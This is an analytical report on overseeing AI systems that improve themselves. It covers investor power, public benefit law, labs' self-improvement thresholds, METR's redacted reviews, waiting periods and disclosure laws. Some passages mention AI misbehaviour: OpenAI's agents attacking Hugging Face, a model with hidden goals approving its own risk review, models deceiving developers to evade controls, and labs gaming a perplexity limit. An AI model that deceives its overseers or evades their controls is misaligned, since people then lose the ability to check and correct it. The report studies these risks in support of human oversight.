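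Some investors also supply computing to the companies they fund, so they earn more when those companies run more experiments. Alphabet is both an investor in Discovery Loop and its long-term cloud computing partner, according to the start-up's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). If Discovery Loop slowed its experiments to check the results, Alphabet could lose rental income. The same conflict exists at Anthropic, where Amazon and Google are investors and suppliers. These investors have a motive to favour speed, but they would also lose a great deal if an accident destroyed the value of their shares.

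Backers who fund several rivals can tolerate more risk than founders. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each of ten start-ups, and each start-up takes a gamble with an 80% chance of ruin and a 20% chance of growing tenfold. On average, two succeed and the investor's $1 billion becomes $2 billion, but each founder has an 80% chance of losing the company. Kleiner Perkins, which backs both Mirendil and Discovery Loop, is in a somewhat similar position to this investor. But an investor in two rivals also has a reason to discourage a race that could ruin both, and could persuade them to share safety methods. There is no public evidence that any of these backers has done either.

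Frontier labs at least have a record of how investors responded to weaker safety commitments. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, traces Anthropic's safety policy alongside its valuation. The rating group SaferAI cut Anthropic's risk-management score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026, Anthropic both removed its commitment to pause and raised money at a $380 billion valuation. Fast-growing revenue is a more likely cause of the rising valuation than weaker promises, but the lower ratings didn't stop investors from paying more.

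Investors have also tolerated caution. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because of its public benefit status, but the company's share sale was the largest ever. Its shares rose when it later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). One day's share price is weak evidence, though, and a six-week delay is a small sacrifice compared with giving up a product.

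### What investors can do

An investor with a board seat can question the chief executive and vote to replace them. Investors can also pay in instalments and withhold the next one until the company meets a condition, such as passing an outside safety test. A cloud provider has more immediate control because it could cut off the compute that a self-improvement loop runs on.

The best-known use of investor power in AI came after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had fired him then left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so investors were not necessarily overriding a safety decision, but they helped defeat the board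 that was supposed to oversee the company.

Google's funding for Anthropic shows that investors can attach conditions to very large sums, but the reported condition concerns revenue, not safety.

Some investors have too little power to force a company to act safely, even if they want to. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, a safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own standards, but that power is written into an agreement with California's attorney general rather than a deal with investors.

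Companies may also delay their initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public. Buntz quotes Altman as saying that the faster self-improvement looks likely to be, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO". A company that waited would avoid the disclosure rules for listed companies during its most rapid progress.

### What public benefit status requires

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. The directors can't ignore people whom an unsafe AI might harm, but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give those people's interests.

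It also makes the duty hard to enforce. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself count as a conflict. The rule would protect Discovery Loop's directors equally whether they delayed a system for safety reasons or studied the risks and decided to go ahead.

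People outside the company can't sue to enforce the balancing duty, because directors don't owe it to them. Shareholders can, but only if those suing together hold at least 2% of the shares. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an August report that Discovery Loop was discussing a valuation of about $10 billion. At that valuation, 2% would be worth about $200 million, so most of its backers probably couldn't sue alone. At a listed company such as Anthropic, $2 million of shares is enough.

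The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and how to measure progress, and the law doesn't require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. If Discovery Loop's charter adopts Dean's aim of spreading the benefits of science "much faster", the directors could count speed as a public benefit.

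Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the case. A company short of capital had borrowed from two existing investors, whose stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% if they converted the debt into shares. Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the case, partly because the shareholders had challenged only the financial side of the decision, not how the directors had balanced all three interests.

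The case also shows how a company that needs cash can lose control to investors, who might then drop its public benefit status. Since 2020, Delaware law has required only an ordinary majority of shareholder votes to do that, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

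## Oversight of systems that change themselves

Customers and investors rarely see the changes a self-improving system makes, so the company running it makes most of the decisions about which ones to allow. These decisions come up at several points. In an automated research loop, software keeps or rejects each experiment. An engineer or another model reviews code before it joins the main codebase. Senior staff approve large training runs and decide whether agents may use each new model to work on the next one.

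Companies should require stronger evidence for changes that are harder to undo. A company can restore an old prompt in seconds, and discarding a bad small model wastes only the compute used to train it. But it can't recall data that an agent has sent to the outside world, and it may never find every effect of a faulty model that spent a month writing training code. A better score may be reason enough to keep an experimental edit, but a new model needs safety tests that the previous model had no chance to alter.

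The most dependable way to stop a loop is to give it a fixed budget of time or compute, because it then stops even if nobody has noticed a problem. Automatic checks and people can stop it sooner, but only for faults they recognise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's review of new models before internal use, its monitoring of what agents have already done, and barriers such as isolated environments, code review and software that blocks some actions. Monitoring past work finds harm only after it happens, while barriers can prevent harm but also get in the way of legitimate work. One chapter is Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may catch mistakes, but its approval is weak evidence of safety, since a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve.

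### The labs' self-improvement thresholds

The largest labs' safety policies add a slower check by setting capability thresholds for AI that does AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, has the most detailed wording. Anthropic would cross its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" would also cross the threshold, meaning that its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the acceleration, and the trend must look likely to lead to more.

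"Twice as fast" here means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or ninefold growth overall. A year at double the pace would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive would fall well short of doubling the pace, which Cotra estimated takes roughly ten times as much research labour.

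OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, measured against a 2024 baseline, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The evidence could be a superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

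Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels, acceleration and automation, and the company kept both in its April 2026 update. Under the September 2025 wording, AI reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

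| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace that counts as crossing | Twice the old rate | Five times the 2024 rate | "Substantially" faster, with no number |
| What crossing triggers | Stronger security and monitoring; outside review if the public risk report omits important evidence; delay in some competitive situations | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A safety case before general release and before large-scale internal use |
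| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

OpenAI's policy has the firmest consequence but the highest threshold for triggering it. A lab that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's test for speed and still be far from OpenAI's Critical level. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be sufficient at that level. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Outside groups had tested the model for biological and cyber risks.

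Google DeepMind staff must write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, a governance body must approve it before general release. Google DeepMind (2025) extended the practice to large-scale internal use for its research thresholds, which matters because a model can speed up research without being released to customers. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment. Without a number for "substantially", outsiders would also struggle to show that Google had crossed a threshold. The company lists both levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon, and forecasters at FutureSearch put the chance that it will report a crossing by the end of 2027 at about 30%.

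Crossing Anthropic's threshold commits the company to delaying development in only two cases. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and it does not yet match them. If several labs are at a similar level and some are careless, neither promise applies, though Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause. It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but it leaves the commitment weakest when the race is most dangerous.

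At Anthropic, the people who approve risk reports are also responsible for the company's success. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each report, then inform the board and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must also approve the report themselves only when the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the same risk anyway.

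### Anthropic's threshold in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR found the evidence for this inadequate. Besides the weaknesses in the staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

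METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do this. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report to rely on. Anthropic also shared some private evidence, including an internal review of the report and results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If a model never left the company, reviewers would have no public experience with it to make up for a weak report.

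By August, the main question was how much AI sped up Anthropic's research. The company told the public that AI had made it significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

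In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

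Anthropic had also changed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. Under the new wording, Anthropic doesn't cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays flat or slows because of other factors, even if AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Rewriting a threshold while approaching it looks bad, but the change probably made little difference here because METR found that the overall pace had risen. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

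The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR's later estimates of overall acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. It therefore matters whether a company acts when it might have crossed a threshold or waits until it is sure. In a 2026 assessment of a model's hacking ability, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. By that standard, Anthropic would have told the public in August that it could not rule out having crossed its own threshold.

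If Anthropic had declared a crossing, an outside review would have been compulsory if the public report left out evidence that readers needed. Anthropic would have had to send the full report to a reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and ask for public comments within 30 days. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust could have requested such a review without a crossing but had not done so. METR's voluntary review appeared about 12 weeks after the August report and 113 days after the date the report covers. If the pace of progress doubled, 113 days would bring as much progress as more than seven months did before.

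For the November review, METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also withheld most of METR's key evidence from publication, so readers have to take much of the judgment on trust.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against the company's intentions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with "low", but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not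 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This review was much lighter, and METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR rated the risk as low because the models' abilities were limited. For self-improving systems, that reason is more worrying than the rating, because limited ability protects people only until the models improve, and the loop is meant to improve them.

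### Training delays and waiting periods

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

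The six-week delay to the training run may do little to postpone the dangers, though. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median forecast that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods that the delayed run will use. But the forecast doesn't measure how well prepared the company will be when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six more weeks of security work before there is a new model to steal could be worth more than the forecast suggests.

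Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, proposes a legal "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The law would start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. A waiting period directly delays the use of a better model to help build the next one, and it guarantees time for testing before that use begins.

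Lifland's forecasts assume that the company keeps the rule in place throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, but the pattern makes sense because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait, so a lab loses only the extra help the new one would have given. The forecast for the longer wait assumes the rule covers every small improvement. But Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving its research agents in many small steps.

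Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Amodei's waiting periods could provide a useful part of the time needed for safety work if an extra year or two were enough, but only a small fraction of it if Lifland is right.

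### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Their suggested measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text:

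perplexity = 2^(−average log₂ of the probability given to each piece of text that actually comes next)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. The NanoGPT Speedrun ends at a perplexity of about 27, which means the finished model is in effect choosing between 27 equally likely pieces of text. Perplexity is attractive as a limit because a lab can measure it with little compute throughout pretraining, before the model has learned to do any particular job. A rule based on it could therefore apply before a dangerous skill appears. The labs would have to agree on the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

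Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, became much better at programming while its model's weights, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same.

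Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game. A lab could stay within a limit by making its model look worse at prediction than it is, for instance by having it spread its probabilities more evenly. Perplexity would rise, but the model would still rank the same word first.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit would then change how labs make models more capable, but might not slow them down. This seems the most serious objection, because it would apply even to a lab that followed the rule honestly. A limit that combined perplexity with scores on difficult tasks would be harder to get around, but labs would have to agree on the tasks and keep replacing them as models solved them.

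### Calls for a joint slowdown

Anthropic argued in June that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. It means a joint slowdown that the participants can verify, because a company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one.

More than 1,000 employees at frontier labs made a similar request in 2026, signing an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. DW11 (2026) notes in *DW11's Shortform* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and several Anthropic co-founders, but no chief executives. The letter is easier to support than an actual slowdown because it asks only for the means to slow down.

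In September, a group including OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton published a more detailed warning, as reported by Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They estimate that once AI can do research at an expert level, one developer could run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's progress happens in weeks.

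The authors stress that an intelligence explosion is far from certain. Limited compute, long training runs, diminishing returns or tasks that are hard to automate could prevent it. They want governments to prepare regardless, because "the window for action may close" once one begins. They ask for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing powerful systems, and ways to pause some AI work. Several of them help run the companies they are warning about, so they have good information and could act on some of their recommendations without waiting for a government.

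Verification is the hardest part of a joint slowdown. A very large training run needs a data centre full of chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide from inspectors. Automated research is easier to hide, because a company can spread small experiments across ordinary computing jobs. But Lifland's forecast suggests that delaying training does little if research continues, so the easiest limit to verify may be one of the least useful. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research. This would limit research directly, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from serving customers.

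### What a 30-person start-up could do

A start-up with 30 employees can't copy a frontier lab's oversight, but its staff can read the changes that a small loop makes. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 changes. If reading each kept change takes half an hour, one engineer can review all 20 in ten hours.

That stops working when the company runs many loops at once. Fifty searches of the same size would produce 1,000 changes in two days. Reading them would take 500 hours, which is more than the 480 or so hours that all 30 employees work in that time. The company would have to read every change that affects the tests, the agents' permissions or the next model's training data, but only a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the changes were harmful, a sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

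The engineer who runs a loop shouldn't be the only person who can approve changes to how it is scored. A second engineer could hold that power, and someone outside the research team could be able to stop the loop, with only the board allowed to overrule them. In a company this small, these people will probably work side by side and own shares in the company, so the arrangement protects better against mistakes than against wishful thinking they share.

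An outside reviewer would help with that. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year of work. At an illustrative $400,000 per person-year, that would cost about $210,000, or 0.03% of what Recursive raised in May. A start-up has fewer systems to examine, so its review could take less time. Finding a suitable reviewer may be harder than paying for one. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and warns against those whose income depends entirely on such clients. It also says there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this work. Several start-ups could share a reviewer, so that none of them provided too much of its income.

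Other useful measures require few resources. The company can store its tests and logs where agents can't edit them, and give every loop a spending limit that only a person can raise. It can repeat its safety tests after a set number of changes instead of once a quarter, since a fast loop may change the system hundreds of times in that time. It can also adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait for models it trains itself, and use the previous version in the meantime.

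Anthropic's threshold would be harder for a new start-up to borrow, because it compares the current pace with progress over at least three generations of models, and the start-up may have released one model or none. The start-up could instead list events that require a decision by the board, such as the first time one of its own models becomes the agent that runs its research, or the first week in which the loop makes more important changes than the staff can read.

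A start-up could not afford everything that Anthropic recommends for AI that can automate research. The recommended security would have to withstand attackers backed by powerful governments, which could cost more than all of a small company's other work. Anthropic's policy suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary rules, which makes sense for a company with a modest coding model. But 30 people with thousands of agents may do as much research as a far larger company, so exemptions should depend on a company's compute and what its models can do rather than its headcount.

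## What companies disclose and what the law requires

To judge the risks of self-improving AI, outsiders would need to know how much of a company's research is done by AI, which unreleased models its staff use, how much compute automated research gets, what has gone wrong, and which safeguards were in place. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily publish some of this. California and the European Union require some of the rest, but lawmakers designed those rules around large models that companies train and then release. Nearly all of the rules can fail to cover a small company that uses AI internally to improve its own AI.

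### Signs of automated research

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for people from frontier labs, government, universities and non-profits. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether AI progress would speed up or level off, but broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one. One fear was that research could accelerate enormously inside a company, with few visible effects until the resulting systems went into use.

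Toner and colleagues list seven signs that would help outsiders follow what is happening inside a company. They consider two of these, measurements of research progress and researchers' impressions, especially valuable and feasible to collect now. The table compares five of the seven with what companies have made public.

| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | Start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the tasks given to AI | Success rates by length of task | Claude leads 26% of research and development | Discovery Loop's count of improvement loops |
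| Research spending | Cost of agents compared with cost of staff | Compute figures shown to METR in private | Recursive's cloud contract |
| Pace of progress | Its own capability index | METR's estimate of about twice the old pace | Recursive's benchmark results |
| Gap between internal and public models | No section on it in the November report | Scores for some unreleased models, through METR | Recursive is the main user of its own system |
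| Researchers' impressions | A section on staff views | Surveys and informal polls | Founders' talks and posts |

OpenAI's November report on research acceleration comes closest to CSET's list. It also covers how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run. But it has no section on the ratio of compute used for experiments designed by AI to compute used for those designed by people. Toner and colleagues suggest this ratio because it would show how far a company's leaders trust AI to choose what to investigate.

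The choice of measure can change the impression a company gives. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Anthropic published both figures, but a company could quote only the first to seem cautious or only the second to impress investors.

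Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, and Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic released its June figures days after filing to go public. The figures may still be accurate, but a company that chooses what to publish can stop publishing a number when it becomes awkward.

Good measurements are also becoming harder to make. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic lowered its confidence in its August estimate of research speed because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. More data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues caution that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect a plateau can often both explain the same evidence, because they start from different assumptions about how research works.

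CSET's list tracks progress rather than safety, so a company could publish every item on it without disclosing an accident such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, asked Britain's AI minister what reporting requirements covered the Hugging Face incident and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026).

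Former employees are another source of information. Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Coxon posted that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post reached a wide audience and showed that someone with inside knowledge was alarmed, but it contained nothing outsiders could check.

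### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's assessment of Anthropic, the source of the best public estimate of research acceleration, shows that an outside reviewer can learn a lot that the public may not get to see. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". Anthropic gave METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Those dates show when an unreleased model could have started helping with research across the company.

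METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the gaps hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

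According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't examine the reasoning behind METR's finding that there was no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. They also have to trust METR's guess about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

Anyone can reanalyse the public benchmark trend, as dprkay did, but nobody outside can do the same with the evidence that METR considered stronger.

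METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the redactions a bigger problem, because outsiders need to see the evidence to know whether they would have reached the same conclusion. A trusted reviewer's summary would be nearly as good as the original only if the evidence pointed clearly in one direction. METR's team was not unanimous about the estimate of twice the old pace, and Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

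Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. Anthropic's February risk report had also relied on private evidence, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

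### Parliament's request for the full version

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, wrote to Anthropic about the missing evidence. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne gave the company a week to hand over the complete assessment or justify each redaction. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined on 4 December, describing the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could help other developers go faster. White also accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

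Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

The second request is harder to refuse on Anthropic's stated grounds, because rivals wouldn't see the material unless somebody leaked it. Anthropic might still worry about that, or about other parliaments asking for the same thing. Commons committees can demand papers but have little practical power over a foreign company that refuses. The US Congress has more power, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

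Companies can also end voluntary access whenever they like. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). White's December letter, however, said the company appreciated its work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

### What the laws cover

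The table gives the terms of California's SB 53 as signed in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026, the EU's AI Act with the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, and one US federal bill as introduced. An "operation" is a single arithmetic calculation, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Does internal use count? | What companies must report |
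|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, for the larger companies | A safety framework, information about released models, summaries of internal-use risks and serious incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Similar compute and revenue tests | Yes, broadly as in California | Similar documents, with incident reports within 72 hours |
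| EU AI Act (general-purpose duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Mostly only if the model also reaches the EU market | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; above 10^25, also notification, risk assessment and serious incidents |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, introduced September 2025) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations | The ban on untested systems applies to release outside the company | Information that the Department of Energy requests for its testing programme |

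California's law comes closest to covering an internal research loop. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from a model that gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public doesn't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

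A company can meet all of these requirements without disclosing how much research its AI does. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model evading its developer's control or helping someone make weapons of mass destruction, but not a model speeding up research. Toner and colleagues conclude that the early transparency laws do little to reveal signs of automation.

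SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow too. A developer has 15 days to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if the theft or loss of control causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either side of whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The attack hurt nobody physically, so the answer would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

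When a company removes trade secrets from a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets. It must also keep the complete version for five years. METR's assessment isn't one of those documents, so Anthropic and METR had to negotiate their own rules, which ended up similar. Neither set of rules lets an outsider overrule the company's choice of what to remove.

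SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who builds the research loop might not qualify. Large developers must give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

New York's lawmakers rewrote most of the RAISE Act to follow California's law. Its main additions are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million for each violation in California. For Anthropic, with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, public embarrassment would probably matter more than either fine.

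The EU's rules cover more companies but generally apply only once a provider puts a model on the European market. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, includes automating AI research among the abilities companies should consider. But Toner and colleagues warn that the EU may have no authority over a model that a company keeps in an American office and uses only to build the next one.

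In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers take part in a federal testing programme before they release a system. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report dangers or violations of law at AI companies, whatever the size of the company's models, so it could matter more to a start-up's employees than any law with a compute threshold. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

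### Would Recursive be covered?

Recursive doesn't meet SB 53's revenue test. Money from investors isn't revenue, and the company had no product on sale when it raised $650 million. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer or are controlled by it. Alphabet's venture fund co-led Recursive's funding, but all the new investors together bought only about 14% of the company, so the fund's stake alone wouldn't make Alphabet's revenue count.

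The compute test is less clear. Recursive has agreed to spend $410 million with Amazon's cloud business. The amount of training this could buy depends on the price of an hour on one chip and how many operations the chip completes each second:

operations = (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × operations per second

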